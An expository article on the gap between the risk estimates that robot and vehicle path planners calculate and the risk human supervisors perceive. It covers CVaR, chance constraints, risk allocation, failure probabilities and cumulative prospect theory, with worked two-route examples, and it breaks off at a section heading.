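# Human risk perception and the risk estimates of autonomous planners

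## Human supervisors and planners that calculate risk

A path planner is software that chooses a route for a robot or vehicle. Many planners also estimate each route's risk as a number, such as the probability of a collision. The human supervisor, who monitors the machine and can correct or stop it, judges the same route from the terrain or a camera image of it, and from experience and feeling. The two assessments often differ. This problem occurs with planetary rovers and drones, and in air traffic control and automated driving.

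*Air-Ground Collaboration with SPOMP* (2024) describes field trials in which three wheeled robots drove themselves between goals at a converted factory site and in a rural area, with cars passing and construction under way. A safety driver followed each robot and could take over. On rare occasions, a robot headed underneath a large truck or a piece of construction equipment because its planner had found a passable route there. The driver thought it looked dangerous and took over "out of an abundance of caution", though the researchers conceded that the robot might have got through. In the same trials, another robot crossed a steep rut beside a road but shut down from the impact.

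That planner rated ground by how easily a robot could cross it and gave no probability of an accident. When a planner does give a probability, the disagreement is easier to see because supervisors can dispute a specific figure.

The literature has no settled name for the difference between the risk a planner calculates for a route and the risk a human supervisor sees in it. "Risk interpretation gap" describes the difference but is not an established term. Two related terms cover it only partly. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, uses "machine risk perception" for a system's ability to infer how likely a hazardous outcome is. It treats "trust calibration", which means matching a person's trust to what the machine can do, as a separate problem. But even a supervisor whose trust in a robot is about right can disagree with its planner about the risk of a particular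 route.

### The machine plans and the person supervises

A typical planner searches through possible routes between a start and a goal, scores each one, and returns the route with the lowest score it has found. If the score is distance, the result is a short path. A risk-aware planner adds danger to the score, so it can return a longer route if that route is safer.

*Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications* (Kaya, Gezer and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for autonomous boats that estimates the probability of a collision or grounding from inputs including water depth, distance to shore and how close another ship will pass. The planner grows a tree of candidate paths outward from the boat and reconnects the branches when it finds a better connection. A single weight sets how much distance counts against danger. Someone has to choose that weight, because facts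 about the sea don't determine it. In 50 simulated trials at each setting, the paths averaged 109 units in length and the estimated probability of an accident averaged about 0.15 when the weight strongly favoured distance. When it strongly favoured safety, the paths grew to about 142 units and the estimated probability fell to zero.

The human's role in this arrangement is called supervisory control. *Space Telerobotics* (Fong, Zumbado and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes it from manual control, in which an operator drives the machine directly, for instance with a joystick. Under supervisory control, the operator gives occasional commands, monitors an automated system, and intervenes only when necessary. *Space Telerobotics* gives Mars rovers as an example. A signal can take tens of minutes to travel from Earth to Mars and back, so operators send a sequence of commands, the rover carries it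 out alone, and the operators learn afterwards how it went.

Usually the machine plans and a person approves the plan, watches its execution, or overrides it. When the communication delay is long, approval is the only practical check. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), human drivers had planned rover routes on Mars for 28 years before generative AI planned two drives in December 2025. One of Anthropic's Claude models set the waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover starts a new set of instructions. Engineers reviewed the route and tested the commands on a virtual replica of the rover before sending them. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

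When the robot is closer, the supervisor can watch it and step in. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot as it explored tunnels. Their screen showed a three-dimensional map with the robot's planned path, pictures from its cameras, and messages about its status. They could redirect the robot by placing a waypoint or shut it down with an emergency stop. They had to work out for themselves, from the map and the pictures, whether the robot was in difficulty.

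### What risk means

Kaya and colleagues, like many engineers, use the definition of risk from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). Under this definition, a risk analyst asks what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a list of scenarios, each with its probability and consequence, and the risk is the whole list.

Risk in this sense differs from hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard to everyone who crosses it, but the risk of crossing is large in a rowboat and small in a liner. Likewise, a boulder field is a hazard, and the risk of driving through it depends on the route and the vehicle.

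Planners usually need to reduce the list to one number, often by multiplying each loss by its probability and adding up the results. Kaplan and Garrick thought this was misleading as a definition of risk. For example, one route might have a one in ten chance of a ten-minute delay, and another a one in a thousand chance of a thousand-minute delay. The average delay is one minute on both routes, but few people would call them the same risk.

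The two authors were also wary of the phrase "perceived risk", which in research on supervisors means how dangerous a person judges a situation to be, as shown by ratings, choices or interventions. The phrase suggests that an absolute risk exists alongside the perceived one. They argued that any attempt to determine this absolute risk produces somebody else's perceived risk. A planner's risk estimate likewise depends on its designers' choices about which scenarios to include and what data to use, so it cannot simply be treated as the truth when a supervisor's impression differs from it.

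Some estimates still deserve more trust than others. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish probability, which is a degree of belief, from frequency, which is the measurable outcome of repeated trials. If a planner gives each of a thousand drives a one-in-a-hundred chance of failure and about ten fail, there is some reason to trust its estimates. This check isn't possible for a single rover on unfamiliar ground, because there aren't a thousand drives to count.

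### Four sources of disagreement

When a planner rates a route as safe but the supervisor wants to stop the robot, the disagreement may have at least four causes. These can occur together, and they call for different remedies.

The planner and the supervisor may have different information. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who didn't know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in carried no risk, and anyone who knew about the snake would have said the opposite. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes a milder case, in which the drivers of the Perseverance rover had ground-level images that the AI had not seen. These images gave the drivers a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, and they divided that stretch of the route more finely than the AI had. Anthropic's account is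 probably right about the ground-level images, although it seems to conflict with NASA JPL's statement that the AI used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on. Anthropic's account is more specific, and the inputs JPL names are orbital images and terrain slopes.

Even with identical information, a supervisor and a planner may have different models of what the machine can do. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, propose that a supervisor mentally simulates how a robot will move and steps in when the simulated robot can no longer be guaranteed to avoid a crash. A supervisor who believes the robot turns more slowly than it does will expect it to swerve earlier. When it keeps going, the supervisor sees a collision coming, although the robot still has room to turn. Familiarity with the machine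 probably matters, since novices in the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues stepped in earlier than people with more experience.

Third, the planner and supervisor may have the same estimates of what could happen and how likely it is, but weigh the probabilities and losses differently. A planner that minimises the average delay treats the two delays in the example above as equal, while a supervisor may care much more about the rare, long one, perhaps because it would ruin the day's work. Given what Kaplan and Garrick say about averages, this preference is not obviously irrational, though it may be if the supervisor treats a one in a thousand chance as though it were one in ten.

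A supervisor and a planner can estimate the same risk for a route and still differ on whether to take it, because their tolerance for risk differs. A two per cent chance of losing a robot may be acceptable when survivors could be at the far end of the tunnel, and unacceptable on a test day. In the boat planner, the weight sets how much extra distance a reduction in danger is worth. Kaya and colleagues note that operational constraints can strongly affect which risks are acceptable, and that their model leaves this out. The planner can also be more cautious than the supervisor. The SPOMP system sometimes treated passable ground as impassable because its designers had tuned it to favour caution over the risk of damage. A supervisor in a hurry might well overrule such a planner to take more risk.

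Better data can settle a dispute about the terrain, and practice with the robot can correct a mistaken idea of how it moves. Neither will necessarily resolve a dispute between parties that weigh losses differently or accept different levels of risk. The supervisor's action rarely shows which kind of dispute it was. The safety driver who stopped a robot in front of a truck may have doubted that it would fit, or may have thought it probably would but seen no reason to risk the robot.

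### Neither side is right by default

Calculating risk does not make the planner the objective party, because its numbers cover only the scenarios on its list. Kaplan and Garrick accept that every such list is incomplete, and they suggest adding a line for "other" scenarios and giving it a probability. A planner without such a line in effect assigns a probability of zero to every hazard its designers did not think of.

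*Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot arm carrying a cup of water over a laptop. The route is geometrically valid because the arm touches nothing, so a planner that checks only for collisions will accept it. A person sees at once that a spill could damage the laptop. In other cases, the planner accounts for the right hazard but the sensors fail to reveal it. In the SPOMP trials, drivers who stepped in to prevent a collision most often did so because of a curb, especially when the robot approached from the upper side, where the system had difficulty telling the drop from a gentle slope.

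People also miss hazards. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, interviewed experienced operators during 16 search missions with real robots, some with an operator in control and some fully autonomous. During an autonomous run, one operator watched a four-legged robot walk into a grassy area and fall, and said they would have moved it away if they had been in control. In a later mission, the autonomous system kept a four-legged robot out of a playground. The same operator said that an operator might have sent it there, where it would almost certainly have fallen over.

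These anecdotes cannot show how often each side is right, but they do show that who is right can change from one patch of ground to the next, even with the same operator and the same kind of robot. NASA JPL's *Risk-Aware Human-Cooperative Planning* starts from a similar idea, that people and robots should share the management of risk to compensate for each other's weaknesses.

### Two costly errors

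A supervisor deciding whether to step in can make two kinds of error. The first is a false positive intervention, in which the supervisor steps in to prevent a failure that the machine would have avoided by itself. This takes time and uses up attention that the supervisor may need for other robots. The second is leaving the machine alone when it is about to fail, which can result in the loss of the machine.

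Research on automation in general has long described both tendencies. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, report that operators often under-use automated aids (disuse) and also rely on them too much (misuse). Parasuraman and Riley, whose work they draw on, warn that overreliance can lead to failures of monitoring, in which the person who should catch an error has stopped looking for it. One operator in the study by Robinson and colleagues gave an example of disuse, recalling a time when "you just want to take over because you don't trust them".

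Reducing one error tends to increase the other. A supervisor who steps in at the first doubt will seldom let a robot crash but will often stop one that was safe, and a more patient supervisor will do the reverse. How early to step in therefore depends on how serious each error would be. The Spirit rover drove into a sand trap on Mars in 2009 and, as Anthropic recalls, never moved again, while a robot on a test course may need only a restart. A supervisor can reduce both errors at once only by judging better which routes are dangerous. The disagreement with the planner could help with this if the supervisor knew the reason for it.

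The errors are harder to count than to define, because once someone intervenes, there is usually no way to find out whether the intervention was necessary. In *SAFARI* (Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged robot went on 11 outdoor missions to map hazards and needed no intervention for 97.6% of the mission time. Operators made some of the takeovers as a precaution because the robot was walking straight towards an obstacle, but it might have turned in time. Simulation avoids this problem. McPherson and colleagues knew which obstacles each of their simulated robots had detected, so they could tell whether an intervention was necessary.

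## How a planner calculates the risk of a route

To estimate the risk of a route, a planner turns sensor readings into a map of hazards, allows for errors in the map and in the robot's position, calculates how dangerous each step of the route is, and combines the results into one figure. Designers make choices at every stage, so two competent teams can build planners that produce different estimates for the same route.

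### From sensor readings to the danger of each step

*STEP* (Dixit, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner for wheeled and legged robots in caves, mines and tunnels. The robots carry lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances and produces a cloud of points. The software merges recent scans, separates the ground from walls and ceilings, and divides the ground into a grid. For each cell, it estimates the height of the ground and the uncertainty of that estimate, which is larger where the lidar has returned few points.

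The software then checks each cell for a list of hazards. The distance to the nearest obstacle indicates the danger of a collision, and a height gap between neighbouring cells indicates a step. The slope and the direction the robot is facing indicate whether it might tip over. A cell with no points may be a hole. The planner combines these hazards and the risk of slipping into one risk score for the cell. Each type of robot needs its own calculation, because a step that stops a wheeled robot may be easy for one with legs.

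A planner that relies on a single best guess of the terrain can rate the ground as safer than it is. *ProTrav* (Zuo, Prágr et al., 2026) gives the example of a hole that the lidar beams don't reach. The best guess for the missing surface is flat ground, so a planner that measures slope on it will rate the hole as safe. The paper's planner generates many possible surfaces that fit the readings, some of which dip sharply. On each surface it calculates slope, roughness and step height, compares them with limits for that robot, and adds them up using weights that the designers choose. This gives each map cell a spread of scores. The planner takes the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, which is roughly an upper limit with 95% confidence. In simulation, more than 90% of runs succeeded, against fewer than 40% with a baseline planner.

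The cost of a cell in ProTrav is a score between 0 and 2, not a probability, so a cost of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance of an accident.

To calculate a probability, a planner also needs a model of how far the robot may stray from its path. Suppose the error in the robot's estimated position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 cm. If the path passes 50 cm from a wall, the robot hits the wall when the error toward the wall exceeds 2.5 standard deviations, which happens about 0.6% of the time. At 60 cm, the figure is about 0.13%. The extra 10 cm removes more than three quarters of the calculated risk, though the two paths would look much the same in a camera image.

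### Expected risk, CVaR and chance constraints

Let Z stand for the total cost of a route, which is uncertain until the robot has driven it. The cost may be in minutes, money or some other unit. If the possible costs are z₁ to zₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected risk is their weighted average:

E[Z] = p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + pₙzₙ

This measure is popular partly because it is easy to compute. The expected cost of a route equals the sum of the expected costs of its steps, even when one step affects another, so a planner can keep a running total as it searches.

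Like Kaplan and Garrick, Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, distrust averages where safety is at stake. They ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a driverless car does not crash on average. They also reject planning for the worst case, because a car that must never crash would never drive.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between these extremes. It is the average cost in the worst given fraction of outcomes. If that fraction is α, one standard formula is:

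CVaR(Z; α) = the minimum, over all values of t, of t + E[max(Z − t, 0)] / α

The best value of t is the cut-off above which the worst outcomes lie. The second term adds the average amount by which those outcomes exceed the cut-off. CVaR equals the expected risk when α is 100% and approaches the worst case as α shrinks towards zero. Some papers, including the one on STEP, use α for the remaining fraction of outcomes, so their 95% corresponds to 5% here.

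A chance constraint works differently. It gives the route no score, and only requires the probability of failure to stay within a set limit, the risk bound Δ:

P(failure anywhere on the route) ≤ Δ

Among the routes that stay within the risk limit, the planner picks the best by another criterion, such as time. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, imagine a passenger in a small automated aircraft who wants to fly from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts. The passenger accepts at most a 0.001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. The planner looks for a fast or fuel-saving path within that limit.

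CVaR has become a common choice for robots on rough ground. *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds* (2025) adopts CVaR because it satisfies a set of consistency rules from finance. In *Risk-Aware Kinodynamic Motion Planning Under Uncertainty For Safe Navigation on Planetary Environments*, Kelkar, Dokania and Nakka (2026) use it to allow for errors in what a robot has learned about the terrain. They report that risk fell by about 97% in simulations and hardware tests. They measured risk as CVaR, which the planner is designed to reduce, so the result doesn't mean 97% fewer accidents.

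The planner in *TravSUITE* (2026) calculates CVaR for every cell of its map. Its risk tolerance falls when the vehicle is moving fast and rises when the vehicle is making little progress. The planner can therefore penalize the same patch of ground more or less heavily even though the ground hasn't changed. A supervisor who didn't know this rule might well mistake the change for a fault.

### Splitting a risk bound over the steps

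A chance constraint applies to the whole route, but a planner can usually calculate probabilities only one step at a time. An exact total would have to account for every combination of errors along the way, and there is generally no formula for that. Many planners use Boole's inequality instead, which says that the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If Fᵢ is a failure at step i, and the planner allows that failure a probability of at most δᵢ, then:

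P(F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(Fₙ) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ

The route meets its bound as long as the shares δ₁ to δₙ add up to no more than Δ.

The planner then converts each share into a safety margin. For the robot beside the wall, splitting a 1% bound equally over ten steps allows a 0.1% risk per step, so the robot has to stay at least 62 cm from the wall throughout.

The shares don't have to be equal. Ono and Williams developed a method called risk allocation, which gives larger shares of the bound to the steps where extra risk improves the route most. Ono and colleagues illustrate it with a racing driver, who gains time by driving close to the wall at a corner but not on a straight. In the wall example, the planner could give the step at a corner 0.55% and the other nine steps 0.05% each. The robot could then pass 51 cm from the wall at the corner but would have to stay 66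 cm away elsewhere. A supervisor may see this as carelessness at the most dangerous point, although the total bound hasn't changed. The method is still in use. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) splits its bound with Boole's inequality and adjusts the shares while the system is running.

Adding up the risks of the individual steps gives a conservative estimate, because the sum counts a run with several failures more than once. If two steps each fail in 1% of runs, and always in the same runs, the true risk of the route is 1% but the sum is 2%. The sum is exact only if no run can include more than one failure.

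How much this matters depends on how the steps are related. Ono and colleagues calculate that if the steps are independent, a planner working to a 1% bound produces a route with a true risk of about 0.99%. If all the steps fail together, the true risk is the bound divided by the number of steps, or 0.01% for a hundred steps. They think most practical problems are closer to the independent case. However, *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) points out that the method ignores correlations between errors, so it becomes more conservative as the planner divides the route into more time steps.

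A planner can add the risks of hitting two obstacles that are far apart with little error, because those collisions are nearly separate events. But a robot that is 40 cm off course will still be about 40 cm off course a tenth of a second later, so a planner that checks its position every tenth of a second and adds up the risks will count much of the same danger repeatedly. If its risk limit is 0.5%, it may then reject a route whose true risk is 0.3%, and a supervisor would have good reason to want to take that route.

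### A worked example with two routes

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a short route or a long one. The short route takes 10 minutes and has a 1% chance of losing the robot. The long route takes 25 minutes and has a 0.1% chance. The designers decide that a loss counts as 1,000 extra minutes.

The risk-adjusted time of the short route is 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 20 minutes. For the long route it is 25 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 26 minutes, so the planner chooses the short route.

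CVaR here is the average time of the worst 5% of drives. In 1,000 drives on the short route, the worst 50 would typically include 10 losses, at 1,010 minutes each, and 40 ordinary drives of 10 minutes, for an average of 210 minutes. On the long route, the worst 50 would typically include one loss, at 1,025 minutes, and 49 ordinary drives of 25 minutes. Their average is 45 minutes, so the long route is much better by this measure.

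With a chance constraint, the planner's choice of route depends on the bound. Both routes meet a bound of 2%, so the planner takes the faster one. If the bound is 0.5%, only the long route meets it.

| Measure | Short route | Long route | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 20 minutes | 26 minutes | Short |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 210 minutes | 45 minutes | Long |
| Worst case | 1,010 minutes | 1,025 minutes | Short |
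| Risk bound of 2% | Allowed | Allowed | Short, as the faster |
| Risk bound of 0.5% | Ruled out | Allowed | Long |

Although the worst-case measure is the most cautious, it favours the more dangerous route, because it ignores probabilities and either route could lose the robot. The CVaR result doesn't depend much on the choice of 5%, because any fraction from just over 0.1% up to 60% also favours the long route.

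The expected-cost result is less robust, because the long route would have been the better route on that measure too if the designers had valued the robot at 1,700 minutes. In *Explicit-risk-aware Path Planning with Reward Maximization*, Xiao, Dufek and Murphy (2019) object that people have to choose such values, or a risk bound, and that the choice is subjective and difficult. They propose a planner that maximises the ratio of reward to risk, so that nobody has to assign a value to the robot. But using the ratio is also a value judgement, since it treats twice the reward as worth exactly twice the risk.

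### Which measures are reasonable

Majumdar and Pavone try to narrow the choice by asking what any sensible measure of risk must do. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes each owner deposit enough money to cover what the robot might cost. The size of the deposit is the agency's measure of the risk, and six axioms constrain how the agency may set it:

- If one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit must be at least as large (monotonicity).
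- A fixed extra charge raises the deposit by the same amount (translation invariance).
- If every cost doubles, so does the deposit (positive homogeneity).
- Two robots together never need a larger deposit than they would separately, since one may do well when the other does badly (subadditivity).
- If the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, the joint deposit is the sum of the separate ones (comonotone additivity).
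- Two tasks with the same possible costs and probabilities need the same deposit, whichever events cause the costs (law invariance).

Some popular measures break these rules. One adds the variance to the mean cost to penalise unpredictability. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, four disturbances are equally likely. The first controller incurs costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse and sometimes better, but it scores 3.75 and the second scores 3.44, so a robot using this measure would choose the second. ProTrav's rule of adding 1.645 standard deviations to the mean has a similar weakness. A cell that certainly costs 1 scores 1, but a cell with a 90% chance of costing 1 and a 10% chance of costing nothing scores about 1.39.

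Value at risk (VaR) is not subadditive. It is the lowest cost that a route has no more than a given probability of exceeding, and it ignores how large the costs above that point are. Suppose one plan costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At a level of 30%, VaR is 2 for the first plan and 1.99 for the second, so the second plan rates better despite its 20% chance of costing ten billion. For the two routes in the worked example, VaR at 5% is 10 minutes and 25 minutes, and neither figure reflects the risk of losing the robot.

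Chance constraints are another form of VaR. Majumdar and Pavone accept them for events that either happen or don't, such as a collision. Chance constraints are unsuitable when failures differ in severity, because a bound on the probability of any collision doesn't distinguish a scraped bumper from a wrecked robot.

The axioms don't settle the dispute over the two routes, because expected cost, CVaR and the worst case satisfy all six. Majumdar and Pavone also doubt whether the two axioms about combining risks apply to low-level control. A humanoid robot can't treat holding its torso upright and directing its gaze as separate tasks, so it is unclear what diversification would mean there.

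When a robot makes a series of decisions, a planner that applies CVaR only to the final cost can also initially reject a plan that it would accept from every position the robot could reach one step later. Nesting the measure solves this problem. At each step, the planner takes the CVaR of a cost that already includes the CVaR of later steps. Dixit and colleagues use this method in STEP, but Majumdar and Pavone concede that the nested figure is harder to interpret. It is a worst-case average of worst-case averages, which would be hard to explain to someone who has to approve the route in a minute or two.

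The choice of measure has similar effects on the road. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes an automated car travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. If the car holds its speed, the chance of hitting someone is 0.1%. Braking gently would make an impact less severe but would raise the chance to 1%, because some pedestrians take it as a sign that they can cross. Stopping hard or moving a metre sideways would avoid a collision. If the designer tolerates a 0.1% chance of collision, the car holds its speed. Under a stricter limit, it stops hard or moves sideways, depending on how far it may leave its lane. Under a worst-case measure with a certain tolerance for severity, it brakes gently. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best under every measure.

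Part of the risk interpretation gap therefore comes from the designer's choice of risk measure. A supervisor who prefers the long route disagrees with the route chosen by a planner that minimises expected cost and agrees with the one chosen by a planner that minimises CVaR, even if the supervisor and both planners use the same figures for the terrain and the robot. People do not necessarily follow any of these formulas. Cumulative prospect theory (CPT), for example, models them as overweighting small probabilities and feeling losses more than gains.

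### What the estimate leaves out

The worked example took the 1% and the 0.1% for granted. Xiao, Dufek and Murphy (2020), in *Robot Risk-Awareness by Formal Risk Reasoning and Planning*, argue that the figures behind most planners shouldn't be taken for granted. Designers choose some quantity, usually closeness to obstacles, call it risk and add it up along the path, but rarely say what the total means. The boat planner by Kaya and colleagues still sums risk over the segments of a path. It uses real estimates of the probability of an accident, but on a long enough path their sum can exceed 100%.

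Xiao and colleagues define the risk of a path as the probability that the robot fails to finish it, whether it crashes or gets stuck. To finish, the robot has to survive every hazard at every step, so:

risk of path = 1 − the product, over all steps i and hazards k, of (1 − rᵢₖ)

Here rᵢₖ is the probability that hazard k stops the robot at step i, given everything the robot has done up to then. Some hazards, such as a nearby wall, depend only on where the robot is. Others, such as a sharp turn, depend on its last few movements, and some, such as the length of a trailing tether, depend on its whole journey.

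The researchers tested the idea with a tethered drone in a staircase. The formula gave one path a risk of 0.714 and the other 0.575. The drone failed on eight of ten flights along the first path and six of ten along the second. The conventional method would have rated the first path safer because it kept further from obstacles, but that path also needed more turns. The result is encouraging, but ten flights per path are too few to confirm the figures. A path with a true failure rate of 50% would produce six or more failures in over a third of such tests. The formula is also sounder than its inputs, because the researchers estimated the risk of each hazard by rough empirical judgement.

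#### Hazards outside the model

At the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah in 2007, rescuers lowered a robot down a borehole to search for victims. The robot failed on all four runs. According to Xiao and colleagues, the causes included a fault in the lowering system, a blockage, water and debris that impaired the sensors, and a tether that tangled and broke. A planner that measured only the distance to obstacles would have missed most of these causes.

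Soft ground is another hazard that a map of the terrain's shape doesn't show. In *Scout-Rover cooperation* (2026), operators drove a rover along two paths over terrain resembling a planet's surface. The first path went straight to each goal regardless of the ground's strength, and the rover never reached the second goal. The rover completed the other path, which was planned from measurements of the ground's strength to avoid the weak area.

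A planner's risk model may cover a type of hazard that the vehicle then fails to detect. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023) note in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* that common measures of danger, such as the time to a collision, generally assume that the vehicle has detected its surroundings correctly. If the software misses a car ahead, it will calculate a low risk of hitting it. Their system constructs alternative scenes, for instance one in which a radar signal that the vehicle had dismissed is a real obstacle. It then estimates how likely a plan that looks safe in the original scene is to be dangerous in the alternative one. This helps only if at least one part of the vehicle's system has picked up the obstacle.

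#### Errors in the probabilities

Even for hazards in the model, the probabilities may be very inaccurate. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, found that most of the approximations then in use for collision probabilities could be wrong by large multiples. *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) reports that some approximations overestimate the danger of every plan, while others underestimate the true probability and allow unsafe plans.

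A much smaller error would change the result of the worked example. If the chance of losing the robot on the short route were 1.6% instead of 1%, the two expected costs would be equal.

Janson and colleagues propose simulating many runs along the path and counting the collisions. If there are more than the limit allows, the planner enlarges the obstacles on its map and searches again, and if there are fewer, it shrinks them. With enough runs, the fraction that end in a collision approaches the correct probability for the simulated robot. This estimate will still be wrong for the real robot if the simulated one has better grip.

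Other planners rate risks without estimating probabilities. *MOAR Planner* (Petit and Lussier Desbiens, 2026) describes a drone for inspecting power lines that rates four risks from 0 to 1 during the flight. Wind has a weight of one half, and communication and satellite positioning have a weight of one quarter each. Higher ratings for these three make the drone keep farther from obstacles. Battery risk has a weight of one and the opposite effect, because a drone with a low battery needs to get home. If wind is rated 1, the battery 0.5 and the other two 0, the effects cancel, and the drone trades distance from obstacles against time exactly as it would in calm air with a full battery. A pilot on the ground would probably judge the two situations differently.

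#### Dependence between steps

When a planner adds up the risks of a route's steps, correlated position errors make the total too high, but other kinds of dependence make it too low. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a wheeled robot that has to cross two muddy areas. Mud from the first builds up on the wheels, so the robot is much more likely to get stuck in the second. Suppose each crossing has a 2% risk with clean wheels, and muddy wheels raise the risk of the second to 20%. A planner that assesses each area separately will estimate the route's risk at about 4%, when it is actually about 22%. Boole's inequality doesn't prevent this underestimate, because the planner is adding the wrong risk for the second area.

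Xiao and colleagues' own planner doesn't solve this problem, because it considers only the last two steps, and the computation grows exponentially as it looks further back. *EGT* (2026) instead predicts how the robot will move when its controller tries to follow a whole path. It then estimates how likely the robot is to stay close enough to the path and make enough progress. Losing grip or tipping over counts as a failure if it makes the robot stray too far or progress too little. The planner can therefore capture dependence between steps without a formula for it, provided its predictions reproduce that dependence.

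#### Harms other than collision

A robot can complete its route without touching anything and still do harm, like the robot arm that carries a cup of water over a laptop. A failure can also do more harm in one place than in another. Petit and Lussier Desbiens found that earlier planners considered only how close a drone came to obstacles, not what it would damage if it fell. Their planner penalizes flying above the power line, even at a safe distance, because a drone that lost power there would fall onto the line. The penalty depends only on the drone's position relative to the line, so it is the same whether the line serves a hospital or is out of service, although the difference would matter a great deal to the line's operator.

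## How people judge the risk of a route

A supervisor may judge a route's risk by reading it from a screen, remembering earlier drives, or watching the machine. How people learn about a danger affects how much weight they give it, so a supervisor can be more cautious than the planner about one route and less cautious about another that is just as risky. The most detailed theory covers choices in which people are told the probabilities.

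### Cumulative prospect theory

A planner calculates expected risk by multiplying each loss by its probability. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) proposed cumulative prospect theory (CPT), a model of human choice in which a value function replaces the size of the loss and a weighting function replaces its probability.

The value function measures gains and losses from a reference point, such as the result the person expected. With the median figures from their experiment, it is:

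v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

The exponent makes each extra minute of delay count slightly less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss count more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. Participants typically accepted a 50% chance of losing $100 only if they also had a 50% chance of winning about $202.

The weighting function is:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

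If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a median γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The figure for losses produces these weights:

| Stated probability | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision weight | 0.8% | 4.0% | 11% | 45% | 77% |

The theory is "cumulative" because it applies the formula to the probability of an outcome at least as bad as the one in question. Suppose a route has a 1% chance of losing the robot and a 4% chance of leaving it stuck for an hour. The formula gives a 1% chance a weight of 4.0%, so losing the robot counts for four times its probability. The weight for getting stuck is the formula's weight for 5%, the chance of either outcome, minus that 4.0%. This leaves about 7%, which is not quite twice the probability of getting stuck.

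Researchers infer a decision weight from a person's choices, and it can differ from the probability the person believes. A supervisor may know that a probability is 1% and still choose as if it were 4%.

The estimates come from 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles for hypothetical money and a series of sure amounts. When the chance of a loss was 10% or less, 80% of their choices were cautious, meaning that they would pay more than the average loss to avoid the gamble. When the chance was 50% or more, 87% of their choices were risk-seeking, meaning that they gambled in the hope of losing nothing. With gains, they tended to gamble when the gain was unlikely and to be cautious when it was likely.

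### The two routes under CPT

The short route in the worked example has a 1% chance of losing the robot and the long one 0.1%, and a loss counts as 1,000 minutes. With a linear value function, so that only the probabilities change, the costs are:

short route: 10 + 0.040 × 1,000 ≈ 50 minutes

long route: 25 + 0.008 × 1,000 ≈ 33 minutes

The expected costs were 20 and 26 minutes, so the choice reverses. A supervisor who follows CPT would overrule a planner that minimises expected cost, even though they agree on the probabilities and the robot's value.

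Restoring the exponent of 0.88 narrows the difference but doesn't change the order. The two routes then seem as bad as guaranteed delays of about 38 and 31 minutes. The factor of 2.25 has no effect here, because every outcome is a loss of time and the factor multiplies them all. It would matter to a supervisor who regarded 25 minutes as normal, because the short route would then offer a gain of 15 minutes against a possible loss, and the loss would count more than twice as much as an equal gain.

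The reversal depends on the weights people give very small probabilities, where the theory is least certain. The long route takes 15 minutes more, so a person would prefer it only if the weights of 1% and 0.1% differ by more than 1.5 percentage points. The formula gives a difference of about 3.1 points, but Tversky and Kahneman say it fits well only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. In their own data, the median participant treated a 1% chance of losing $400 like a sure loss of $14, which implies a weight of 3.5% if value is linear, but treated a 1% chance of losing $200 like a sure loss of $3, which implies 1.5%. A supervisor who gave a 1% risk the lower weight, or who treated both risks as zero, would choose the short route.

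CPT and CVaR lead to the same choice for these routes, but they differ when a loss is likely. Suppose one route has a certain delay of 60 minutes, and another has a 90% chance of a 70-minute delay and a 10% chance of none. A planner that minimises either expected delay or CVaR chooses the certain delay. Under CPT, the 90% chance gets a weight of 77%, so the gamble seems like a delay of about 54 minutes and the supervisor takes it. CPT therefore doesn't describe people as generally cautious, and making a planner more risk-averse isn't enough to match their choices.

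### A test with paths through a shop

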